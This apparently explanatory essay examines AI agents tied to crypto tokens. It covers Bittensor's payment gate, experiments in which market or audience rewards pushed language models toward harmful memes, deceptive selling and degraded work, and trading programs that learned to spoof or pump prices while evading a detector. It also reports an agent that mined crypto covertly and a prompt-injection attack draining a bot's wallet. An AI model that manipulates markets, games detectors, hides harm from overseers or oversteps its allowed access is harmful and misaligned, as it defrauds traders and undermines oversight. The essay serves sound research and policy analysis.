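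Since 27 July 2026, the share from the June formula has been only the input to another calculation, which Bittensor calls a gate. The software multiplies each subnet's share *s* by:

$$\frac{1}{1+(\theta/s)^3}$$

It then scales the results so that they add up to 100% again. Before this scaling, a subnet whose share equals the bar *θ* keeps half of it. A subnet with twice that share keeps 89%, and one with half that share keeps 11%. The upgrade originally set the bar by working down from the largest share until the subnets covered 61% of the total. According to the official documentation, the bar is now the 32nd-highest share.

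Bittensor estimated from a snapshot of prices that the gate would cut the 94 lowest subnets' share of payments from 38.4% to 12.5% and raise the top eight's share from 32.8% to 52.7%. This makes owning an idle, low-priced subnet much less profitable.

It also makes manipulation more profitable for subnets near the bar. According to Bittensor, a subnet ranked 36th that increases its share of demand by 10% gets about 26% more TAO. An owner who buys the token can get the same increase as one who attracts new supporters, though the announcement presents it as a reward for growth. In a constant-product pool, an owner can raise the price by 10% with a purchase equal to about 5% of the pool's TAO. The owner would have to keep the price there long enough for the average to catch up, but would then receive more than twice the increase that the June formula gave for the same purchase.

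### Switching off subnets by hand

While the developers were revising the formula, Bittensor's leaders also began deciding for themselves which subnets deserved payment. In May 2026 Steeves announced that the network would block emission to some of them, starting on 26 May. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* lists his targets:

- subnets that had burned all their miners' rewards for a long time and had no plan to start work
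- subnets with no code that paid rewards to their own accounts
- abandoned subnets
- subnets that exploited Taoflow, such as subnet 104

Steeves promised to consider each case individually and called the measure temporary.

On 22 June, the Opentensor Foundation, which helps develop Bittensor, went much further and stopped TAO payments to 57 subnets, nearly half of the network, because they weren't paying miners or had no working code. TAO Daily's *A Lot Has Been Happening in Bittensor Lately, Let’s Unpack Them* gives the full list and describes the removals as routine Monday maintenance. Teams could ask for reinstatement and still received their own subnets' tokens.

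The list included subnet 28, the apparent former memecoin, but also some that investors evidently liked. Subnet 62 (Ridges) had been among the three most widely held by large TAO investors on 1 May. Subnet 83 had the 18th-highest share of demand five weeks after the foundation cut it off, according to Taostats. It may have started paying miners again by then. If not, investors were putting a high price on a project that the foundation considered inactive.

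Travis Millott, a Bittensor supporter who publishes as Tao Templar, accepted the criteria but objected to giving anyone this power. He argued that temporary controls tend to become permanent, and that nobody could stop the people in charge if they misused them. He wanted the power to expire automatically on a fixed date. He also thought it might have been better to leave the bad subnets alone, because their income was visible evidence that the payment rule was broken, and blocking them one by one would reduce the pressure to fix it.

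His argument about evidence has some force, since a formula can seem to work better than it does when people remove its worst results by hand. But leaving the subnets alone would have meant paying them from a fixed supply of TAO, which would have left less for teams that were doing the work. Events have so far supported his argument about permanence, as the temporary measure of May had become a weekly routine by late June. Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* shows that new subnets now start with TAO payments switched off, and they get no TAO until someone with central authority turns the payments on, however much investors are willing to pay for their tokens.

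A separate proposal, Root Reborn, would let validators choose which subnet tokens to buy with income that the network now automatically converts to TAO. Yuma, one of the largest validators, objected that validators could favour subnets in which they already had a stake or whose owners offered them inducements. Rao and colleagues had made nearly the same complaints about the original votes. Steeves replied that participation would be optional, that validators would be risking their own money, and that the market would punish bad choices.

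Steeves describes central control as a stage the network needs to pass through, and he plans to end it partly by improving the market. One planned change would let traders sell subnet tokens short, so that optimists no longer set the price alone. A trader who discovered that a subnet had no working code could then profit by betting against its token and publishing the evidence. But short selling is risky in a small pool, because the subnet's owner can push up the price before the trader has to buy the tokens back.

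## Experiments on language models rewarded by an audience or a market

Bittensor changed in many other ways while it was revising its payment rule, so the effect of each version is hard to isolate. In an experiment, researchers can change only the reward. Several groups have done this with language models, though they used memes, sales pitches and arithmetic instead of crypto tokens.

### Feedback and goals in the prompt

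In 2024 Pan and colleagues reported that when a language model revised its posts to raise engagement, the posts also became more toxic. The model received the feedback in its prompt, so this happened without further training. Marino and Juels cite the work for their example of an agent that becomes a troll to get retweets. Models have changed a great deal since then, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

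A later experiment suggests that the problem persists. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) put ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, into a simulated market for memes. In each round, a model reads about a real event, such as Will Smith slapping Chris Rock, then chooses a meme and a forum to post it in, and earns simulated upvotes. Some of the memes use slurs, mock disabilities, present invented claims as fact or call for violence. The prompt warns that the site may remove these harmful memes. A high-pressure version of the prompt adds that the model must reach a financial target to stay in the market.

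On average across the ten models, 43% of choices were harmful in the ordinary version and 58% under pressure. The share rose for every model, from 39% to 61% for GPT-5.1 but only from 31% to 38% for Mistral Small.

The increase appeared in the first round and didn't grow afterwards, so the models were responding to the prompt rather than to what had been rewarded in earlier rounds. Sakib and colleagues attribute it mainly to the elimination rule, not to the reward or the threatening language. In projects like Spore.fun, where agents "died" below a certain valuation, telling an agent about the rule might therefore change its behaviour before its token had traded.

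Under pressure, most of the models also wrote less about the harm. GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm in all of its harmful choices in the ordinary version, but in only 43% of them under pressure. When models judged 92 memes outside the market, they called 81 harmful, but inside the market they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes. This measure counts words from a fixed list, so it doesn't show whether a model detected the harm. But an operator who relied on an agent's stated reasons to spot bad behaviour would see fewer mentions of harm under pressure, when bad behaviour was more common.

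In another version, three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves. They recommended harmful memes an average of 9.1 percentage points more often than they had chosen them as investors. An agent may therefore behave this way even when it promotes someone else's token rather than its own.

Sakib and colleagues also conclude that harm is unprofitable, but they set the payoffs themselves. Harmful memes usually had the highest potential score, but a 30% chance of removal made them a worse choice on average, and memecoin markets have no such rule. The paper describes the two Gemma models, which chose the most harmful memes, as consistently among the lowest earners, but under pressure, one of them had the third-highest return of all 20 results.

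The paper's claim that punishment fails has a similar problem. Models chose harmful memes 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. But models that post a lot of harmful memes have more of them removed, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal. The gap could exist even if every model became slightly more careful after each removal.

Feedback might matter more when bad behaviour is rewarded. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how an agent whose prompt contains its past actions and rewards can gradually stop behaving as it was trained to if self-interested choices keep earning higher rewards. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts could rewrite their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Lobstar Wilde could similarly edit the file that described its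 personality.

### Copying whatever ranks well

The studies of executives give good evidence that people respond to a price. It is less clear what happens to the price as a signal when many operators study and copy the winners. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of copying in *CHASE*, using web documents that compete for a high rank.

One language model ranks the documents for each search query. A statistical model then finds the five features, such as length or readability, that best distinguish the top tenth from the rest. Another language model rewrites some of the other documents to match the top tenth on those features. The cycle repeats for 20 rounds, while a third language model separately scores the quality of the documents.

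At first, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better. This link weakened in all six subject areas, and for general web queries the correlation fell from 0.20 to about 0.10. Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which the rewriting aimed at random features. In the three areas where they tried this, the correlation fell less or not at all:

| Subject area | Change when copying winners | Change with random targets |
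|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

This is a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's narrow sense, although the average quality score barely changed in several areas and rose in retail. If agent tokens work the same way, copying successful agents could make price a worse guide for investors without making the typical agent any worse.

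### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025) tested the training channel in *Moloch's Bargain*. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. They prompted the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

For each product, politician or story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce texts like the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They compared trained and untrained models on 1,024 new cases per job, using GPT-4o to check for harmful content.

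The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference to the audience.

| Job and model | Win rate against untrained model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
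| | | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| | | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harms increased, and nine also increased with the simpler training method. But the harm wasn't proportional to the gain. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while selling hardly any better, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures. "Bargain" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since some models became more harmful with almost no gain.

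The percentages in the paper's abstract are relative increases, which make the effects sound larger than the absolute changes. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. The change is real and appeared in all three runs of the judge. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from Llama models trained by different methods. The 14% is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% in the table. In two of the judge's three runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining run.

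### How far to trust the audience and the judge

El and Zou compared the simulated customers with real people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it at a similar rate, 55.9%. The reported statistical test treats the 925 answers as independent, although each participant gave about 24 of them. The participants spent no money and couldn't discover that a product was worse than described. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated claims.

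The harms depended on how the researchers described the audience. The main experiment used short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these with demographic profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, training improved the win rates by similar or larger amounts, but some of the harms went away:

| Harm | Average change, biographies | Average change, demographic profiles |
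|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Invented figures in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Invented figures on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Exaggerated selling and populist language are therefore the more dependable results, and exaggerated selling is the closest to promoting a coin. But neither audience was made up of crypto traders, who may tolerate nonsense that ordinary shoppers wouldn't, or may have learned to distrust it.

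The automated judge is harder to assess. El and Zou define disinformation as any figure that isn't in the source, so the judge should flag a harmless number and pass a lie without numbers. They compared its verdicts with human ones on 20 examples of each harm. It did well on most harms, but missed four of the ten cases of unsafe encouragement.

Ten harmless examples of each kind are too few to measure false alarms when the harm is rare. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest sales pitches, it would still have a 90% chance of getting ten honest ones right, yet false alarms alone could account for the 0.9% it flagged for the untrained Qwen model. A constant error rate would cancel out when comparing models before and after training, but not if the judge wrongly flags lively writing more often, since the training encourages such writing.

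The comparison also lacks a control model trained on randomly chosen drafts. Any further training can weaken behaviors a model learned earlier, including factual accuracy. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the audience's preferences.

Repeating this kind of training on an open model requires no special access. Each run took El and Zou one to two hours on a single processor. They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election job but accepted the sales and social media jobs.

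### Selection without intention

In both the meme market and El and Zou's experiment, the model's prompt included an instruction to succeed. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no such instruction in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. The agents did arithmetic without knowing that they were in a market.

Each simulation had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same question, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of simulated money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them one unit for each token they wrote, meaning the small pieces of text a language model produces, not crypto tokens.

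An agent that is right a fraction *a* of the time and writes *t* text tokens per answer can expect to make, per round:

$$\text{accuracy market: } 100-500(1-a) \qquad \text{text market: } 100-t$$

An agent therefore breaks even in the accuracy market if it is right 80% of the time. In the text market, it breaks even if it writes 100 text tokens, however bad its answers are. Answers in the first round of the text market averaged 309 text tokens. An agent that kept writing that much would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

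Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite its prompt "with variation" to create a replacement. They didn't tell the model what kind of variation would help. In a third, neutral version with no money, they removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. They ran each version ten times.

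| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Text tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No rewards | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The text market made the agents nearly useless, even though nothing in it rewarded wrong answers. Sonnet gets long multiplications right mostly by writing out the steps. Prompts that discouraged this saved money, so they survived and spread. By the end, surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from one original prompt.

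Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew how the market paid, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback. So there was no scheming, and no agent had even a mistaken idea of what would be rewarded. Nor did rewriting alone make the prompts worse, because accuracy in the neutral version rose to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but if rewriting alone had any effect, it made answers longer and better, and selection outweighed that effect.

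Spore.fun's rules could have worked the same way, with valuation in place of the text bill. But selection for one trait damages another only if the two are linked. In the arithmetic experiment, accuracy and length correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. No comparable figure exists for agent tokens. If agents that are good at getting attention are also good at their jobs, selection by price would improve both. Pilgrim and colleagues also used one model and one task, adjusted some settings in a pilot, and had a market that paid in full for wrong answers. Customers who checked the answers would have stopped the decline.

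Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI and predict the same neglect of unmeasured work. Their proof assumes that effort on one quality does not improve another, which is often false. For example, a trading agent's clear explanation of its losses could be both good work and good publicity.

### No direct test with a token's own price

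No published experiment appears to have rewarded a language model with the price of its own crypto token. The closest is *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), which studied agents trading in a tournament that periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market capitalisation. The failures it describes concern trading, not promotion, but they show that such agents are sensitive to how a prompt presents financial information. When the developers moved one sentence about fees to the first paragraph, without changing the wording, model or market, the rate at which agents cited fees rose to 74%. The agents also treated percentages meant as minimums as targets. A token price that an operator includes in a prompt as background might influence agents in a similar way.

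Applying these experiments to token prices therefore requires some inference, starting with the assumption that token buyers resemble the simulated audiences. Those audiences chose the text they liked better, but a trader may buy a token because of a post they find stupid if they expect other people to buy the token too. This could make hype more rewarding than it was in the experiments, but nobody has measured the effect.

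Another step concerns how clearly the reward identifies what worked. El and Zou's model got 20 votes on each pair of drafts, whereas a token has one price, which moves for many reasons. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that rallies spread from one memecoin to others regardless of fundamentals. Suppose promotional posts raise a token's price by *δ* more than ordinary posts on average, and the price also swings at random by a standard deviation of *σ* after each post. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the number of posts needed of each kind is:

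$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If *σ* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, that means 800 promotional posts and 800 ordinary ones. If promotion raises the price by 10%, eight of each are enough. An agent or operator learning from price would therefore learn little from routine posts and a lot from rare, dramatic events, such as Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift, including some unrelated to the price rise.

The experiments also measured something slightly different from drift toward hype. El and Zou's models had one job at a time, so they could become less honest in their promotion but couldn't neglect a mission in order to promote themselves. The arithmetic experiment comes closer because the agents got worse at the work itself, but they wrote less rather than turning to publicity.

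Prices might even push the other way. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a theoretical model of AI agents that care partly about their firm's profit and partly about a score that is worthless to the firm's owner. If agents across the economy divert computing power to the score, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. This restraint requires agents to have a stake in real profits, which a revenue-sharing token might provide but a memecoin can't.

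Researchers could fill this gap by testing whether a token's price pushes its agent toward hype, without risking anyone's money. They could give identical agents a mission, such as writing market reports, along with a social media account and a token that simulated traders buy and sell. One group would see its own token's price in the prompt, a second would see the price of an unrelated token, and a third would see no price. People who didn't know which group an agent belonged to would then grade the reports and count the promotional posts. If the first two groups promoted their tokens equally often, the cause would be seeing a price in the prompt, not the reward.

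## Market manipulation: what trading programs learned and what the law forbids

An AI agent can legally promote its own token. If its praise is truthful and it discloses that its operator owns some of the token, readers can allow for the bias. They can't do this if the agent leaves out the operator's stake. An agent can also manipulate the price without posting anything, for example through wash trading. A rising price rewards all of this conduct, so any limits have to come from the law or from how developers train and restrict the software.

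### What European law forbids

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has prohibited manipulation of crypto markets since 30 December 2024, which was too late for Truth Terminal's first posts about GOAT. The wording in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 91 Prohibition of market manipulation* (2023) bans attempts as well as completed manipulation. It covers:

- trades, orders or other behaviour likely to give a misleading signal about a token's supply, demand or price, or to hold the price at an artificial level, unless the person had legitimate reasons
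- trades or other activity likely to affect the price, combined with any form of deception
- spreading information likely to have those misleading effects, including rumours, if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false or misleading

Article 91 also gives an example of manipulation that closely fits agent tokens. Someone buys a token, uses their access to traditional or electronic media to voice an opinion about it, and then profits from the opinion's effect on the price. This is manipulation unless they disclose the conflict of interest at the same time "in a proper and effective way". The opinion doesn't have to be false, so an operator who sincerely admires the agent can still break this rule by selling, without that disclosure, when the agent's posts raise the price.

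A public wallet address is probably not enough disclosure, because most readers won't look up what a post's author owns. A sentence in the post stating those holdings would be safer.

The rule is less clear about operators who don't sell. Article 91 doesn't define profiting, so an unsold holding that has risen in value may or may not count. Trading fees may be a bigger gap. On Virtuals, a creator who owns none of the agent's tokens can still earn fees when a post causes a surge in trading. A right to fees isn't obviously a "position" in the token, so this creator may fall outside the rule on opinions, though not the ban on false information.

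The accompanying rule on scope, published by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, covers conduct by any person, inside or outside the EU and on or off a trading platform. It applies only if the token has been admitted to trading on a platform or someone has requested its admission. The law firm Mamo TCV takes this to mean an EU platform. Once such a platform lists a token, manipulating its price through a decentralised exchange also breaks the law.

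A new memecoin that trades only in a liquidity pool is therefore probably outside these rules. They start to apply once the coin is popular enough for a European exchange to list it, and by then the promoters may have sold. *Crypto-asset market abuse under EU MiCA* (2024) notes that MiCA's approach is based on the EU's general market abuse law but leaves out some provisions because many crypto companies are small.

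According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, member states must let regulators fine manipulators, with a maximum fine of at least €5 million for individuals and at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for companies. The maximum must also be at least three times the profit, which raises it above €5 million for an individual who gained more than about €1.7 million. Regulators can also make offenders give up their profits and temporarily ban them from trading. Countries that already had suitable criminal penalties could keep those instead.

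ESMA's *Guidelines on supervisory practices for competent authorities* (2025) advise national regulators to consider monitoring social media, because false information spreads there more in crypto than in traditional markets. Regulators can use software to search for keywords and patterns, with people checking the results. The guidelines name influential social media users as a possible risk but don't mention AI agents. They also tell regulators to focus on the greatest risks, taking audience size into account. An agent with a million followers might therefore attract attention, but a hundred small agents each promoting a small token probably wouldn't.

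### Memecoins and intent in the United States

In February 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that, in their view, typical memecoins aren't securities. Under that view, sellers don't have to register them, and buyers aren't protected by securities law, including its rule that paid promoters must disclose their payment. The staff statement has no legal force of its own. The staff left fraud involving memecoins to other federal and state agencies, and their statement doesn't cover products labeled as memecoins just to avoid securities law. A token that promises a share of an agent's revenue or a fund's profits is harder to classify as a typical memecoin.

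Intent often matters more under American law than under MiCA. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gives the example of spoofing, which the Commodity Exchange Act defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. Spoofing makes other traders see demand or supply that isn't real. Under Commodity Futures Trading Commission guidance, reckless trading isn't spoofing. If a program learned to spoof without anyone intending it, perhaps nobody has broken this rule.

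Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's similar conclusion that someone who built a trading program without intending manipulation might not be responsible under US rules if the program manipulated a market anyway. By contrast, MiCA's ban on misleading trades doesn't mention intent, and its ban on false information also covers people who should have known the information was false. Regulators consider whether someone acted deliberately or negligently when they set the penalty.

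### An agent that praises its own token

Here is how Article 91 would probably apply to some typical conduct, assuming that an EU platform has listed the token:

| Conduct | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The agent truthfully praises the token and discloses the operator's holding | Lawful |
| The agent does the same without disclosure, and the operator sells at a profit after the price rises | Manipulation |
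| The agent invents a partnership with a famous company | Manipulation if the person responsible knew or ought to have known it was false |
| The operator trades the token between two of their own wallets to fake demand | Manipulation, whatever the agent posts |
| The treasury openly buys the token | Depends on whether the purchases make the price artificial and whether there is a legitimate reason |

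Regulators can impose these penalties on people and companies but not on software, so the most likely defendant is the agent's operator. An operator who picks each post from a set of drafts, as Andy Ayrey did for Truth Terminal, would find it hard to deny responsibility for what the agent publishes.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the agent posts while its operator is asleep. A regulator could argue that the operator connected the model to the account knowing that language models make things up, and so should have known that false claims were likely. That argument seems strong for an invented partnership, but weaker for a subtle exaggeration that a careful person might have missed. The rule on opinions is also hard to apply, because the software posted the opinion while the operator owned the tokens. To apply it, a court would have to treat the agent's post as the operator's own.

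Other people could also be liable. A trader who buys a token and then tricks an agent into praising it has arguably sent the market a misleading signal through someone else's software. A company that runs many agents may be responsible for all their posts. The developer of the underlying language model is less likely to be held liable, because it usually has no connection with the token and gains nothing from the price.

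Operators may also behave worse because an agent stands between them and the people they mislead. Marino and Juels cite research suggesting that even well-meaning people are more willing to act unethically through an agent. For example, an operator who would be embarrassed to write "this coin is going to the moon" might let an agent post it.

### Learning to push a price

All of the conduct in the table could be a human's idea. Several researchers have tested whether a program rewarded only for profit can also learn to manipulate markets by itself. Most of these experiments used small learning programs that predate current language models.

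Mizuta's program began with 10,000 random trading schedules, each a list of 800 decisions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The program tried every schedule in a simulated market with 900 other traders, kept the 400 most profitable unchanged, and replaced many of the rest with altered combinations of those 400. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, which required 15 million simulations.

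The best schedule began with heavy buying that pushed the price up. Other traders expected the rise to continue and kept buying, so the program could sell its shares to them at a profit. Nobody had given it this strategy. In a comparison run where its trades had no effect on prices, the program just bought shares while they were below their underlying value. That setup resembles backtesting, in which developers try out a strategy on historical data.

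Mizuta therefore suggests that a program can't discover manipulation through backtesting, because its trades don't affect the price there. A program can discover it by learning in a real market or in a simulation where prices respond to its trades.

Mizuta ran the whole process only once, so the experiment shows that such learning is possible but not how often it would happen. Every simulation also used the same random numbers, so the program could in effect memorise how one market would respond. The other traders were easy to lead, because the largest weight they could put on recent price changes was 100 times the largest they could put on the share's underlying value. That assumption is perhaps fair for people who buy memecoins, though it would be strange for investors in a large company.

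### Losing money on trades to move a benchmark

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies a trader whose profit depends on a price set outside the market where it trades. A financial benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from recent trades, that determines payments on other contracts. In the LIBOR scandal, for example, banks distorted an interest-rate benchmark.

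The simulation had one trader whose outside contracts depended on the benchmark, and many others who were unaffected by it. The manipulator followed simple fixed strategies in one version and learned its strategy in another through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Manipulation made the trader do worse in the market itself, but its gains from the benchmark more than made up for this. The other traders did worse as a group, and anyone on the opposite side of the manipulator's outside contracts would also have lost.

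This fits some agent tokens better than an ordinary pump and dump does, because a higher price can trigger a payment from outside the pool. For example, owners of Bittensor subnets could buy their own tokens to attract emission, and a launch rule that releases funds at a certain valuation creates a similar opportunity. An investigator who looked only for trading profits would miss this manipulation, because the trades themselves may lose money.

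### Learning to spoof, then learning to avoid it

Byrd tested whether a trading program would learn to spoof, and whether training could prevent it. The simulated market contained 500 traders who placed semi-random orders, 500 who compared the price with their own estimate of the share's value, and ten fast traders who predicted price moves from other traders' orders. The learning program's reward was its profit in dollars minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

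A restricted version of the program could buy and sell at once but couldn't cancel orders. It made a modest profit without spoofing. An unrestricted version could also place orders below the current price and cancel them. It began to spoof without any instruction or example, and profited mainly at the expense of the fast traders.

To discourage this, Byrd trained a neural network to detect spoofing from a trader's 20 most recent actions. The examples came from a spoofer that Byrd had programmed by hand. In tests on new examples from the same market, the detector missed only one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences. Byrd then used its score, *Θ*, to reduce the program's reward for profitable trades:

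$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

Here *r* is the original reward. A $1,000 profit with a detector score of 0.9 would count as only $100. In another version, the program evaluated each possible action and was less likely to choose those that would raise the detector's score.

The table gives average results for a simulated day. The last column is the average for each fast trader, excluding the one nearest the exchange.

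| Program | Its profit | Detector score | Result for each fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that couldn't cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with screened actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the last two programs stayed highly profitable without learning to spoof, but this treats a low detector score as proof of honest trading. The fast traders still lost about 50 times as much as they did against the fixed honest strategy, and the programs earned about 40 times as much as that strategy did. The programs may have found legitimate methods that the simpler programs missed, or a form of manipulation that the detector couldn't detect. In the second case, the detector's score had become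 another proxy for the programs to exploit. Byrd acknowledges that the method can prevent only the behaviour that the detector detects.

The program had some advantages that a real trader might lack. For example, it could reach the simulated exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the other fast traders needed at least 21 microseconds. But the risk may extend beyond unusual simulations. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) models when a learning program will spoof, and found that conditions on the Nasdaq stock exchange favoured spoofing. This is a prediction from estimated market conditions and is not evidence that any program had spoofed on Nasdaq.

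Spoofing in this form would be difficult for many token agents because they trade in liquidity pools, which complete each trade immediately and have no waiting orders to cancel. An agent could still start a trend in a pool, as Mizuta's program did.

### What changes with language models

A language model can learn about manipulation from its training text, which contains many descriptions of pump-and-dump schemes, without running millions of simulations. Backtesting therefore offers less protection than it did for Mizuta's program, because a model that has practised trading only on historical prices may already associate promotion with a rising price.

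*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), by the researcher who ran the spoofing experiment, added a language model to a trading program that learns. The program controlled the model's posts on a feed that other simulated traders read, and it learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of those posts.

This experiment is closer to a token agent than the earlier ones are, because trading and posting served the same reward. It supports the idea that a program rewarded for profit can learn to use publicity to move prices. But the trading program learned this strategy and used the language model to carry it out, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would choose manipulation if given a wallet, a token and a stated mission.

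### Has a deployed agent done this?

No enforcement action, court ruling or blockchain study appears to have established that a deployed token agent manipulated a market on its own initiative. Proving this would require evidence that the agent misled buyers or distorted the price, and chose to do so without an operator's instruction. The best-known accusations are against people, and if the allegations in the Zerebro lawsuit are true, the supposed agent was a front for ordinary human manipulation.

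The lawsuit over ai16z, which also alleged hidden human control, ended without a ruling. Truth Terminal endorsed a coin it held, but people had urged it to, and Ayrey could choose among its drafts. aixbt's posts moved some prices, although a commentator can do that without intending to mislead anyone.

Lobstar Wilde may come closest to market manipulation, because it repeatedly bought its own token to give away. But the purchases were small. If the pool held about $48,000 in SOL, as the recipient's later sale suggests, a $320 purchase would have raised the price by about 1.3%. Lobstar Wilde also announced the gifts publicly, and anyone who sold the gifted coins would have pushed the price back down. The purchases are hard to call deceptive without evidence that the bot or its maker, Nik Pash, used the gifts to disguise an attempt to support the price.

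The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that agents don't manipulate markets. Wallet records don't show whether a person or an AI system decided to buy, so an agent could have caused some of the memecoin price jumps that Mongardini and Mei found.

### Marino and Juels's warning

This difficulty is part of Marino and Juels's argument, in a 2025 paper, that access to cryptocurrency gives AI agents new ways to cause harm. They first note that no bank can block or reverse an ordinary blockchain payment, and that addresses don't reveal their owners. Smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, can hold money and pay it out automatically, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

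In the paper's main example, someone tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings in any way it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme through a smart contract. Marino and Juels identify three problems with this. The contract could keep attracting victims after the agent stopped running ("autonomy"). Investigators might be unable to trace the scheme to the agent ("anonymity"). The agent could also use automatic payments to hire accomplices who would not otherwise trust it ("automaticity").

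An agent could cause these problems without a token of its own. Money is useful for nearly any goal, so an agent might seek crypto to help with an unrelated task. Having its own token would also give it an incentive to influence what other people believe the token is worth.

Marino and Juels have since updated the paper with three incidents that they regard as early evidence. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent under development had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without instructions. An attacker used malicious commands to make aixbt send away about $100,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Lobstar Wilde made its accidental gift. (The paper describes this as an attempt to give away $100 in SOL that raised SOL's price by 32%, but Pash reports a gift of LOBSTAR, and LOBSTAR was the coin that soared.)

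These incidents support parts of the warning. The Alibaba agent apparently sought money without being told to, although mining doesn't mislead buyers or distort a token's price. The other two show how costly an error or attack can be when no bank can cancel the payment. No agent in these incidents deliberately manipulated a market or hired accomplices through a smart contract.

Marino and Juels also consider objections. Criminals usually need an exchange to turn crypto into ordinary money, and exchanges can check their identities. Some issuers can freeze their tokens, and investigators can follow payments on a public blockchain. Critics might add that these are familiar crypto crimes, only committed by AI agents. Marino and Juels reply that AI agents can operate on a much larger scale than people and may pursue harmful goals that nobody gave them.

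An agent that depends on hype is also vulnerable because it needs a public audience. Regulators may be unable to switch off its smart contract, but X can suspend its account. A suspension wouldn't stop an agent that manipulated prices through trades alone.

To reduce the risk, Marino and Juels recommend testing agents for harmful uses of crypto before release, limiting how much they can spend, and monitoring their known wallets. They also suggest wallets that need a human signature for some transactions. In a token project, this requirement could stop an agent from spending its treasury to push up its token's price. It would also give investigators someone to question about approved trades, although a person who approves hundreds of trades a day may not look closely at any of them.
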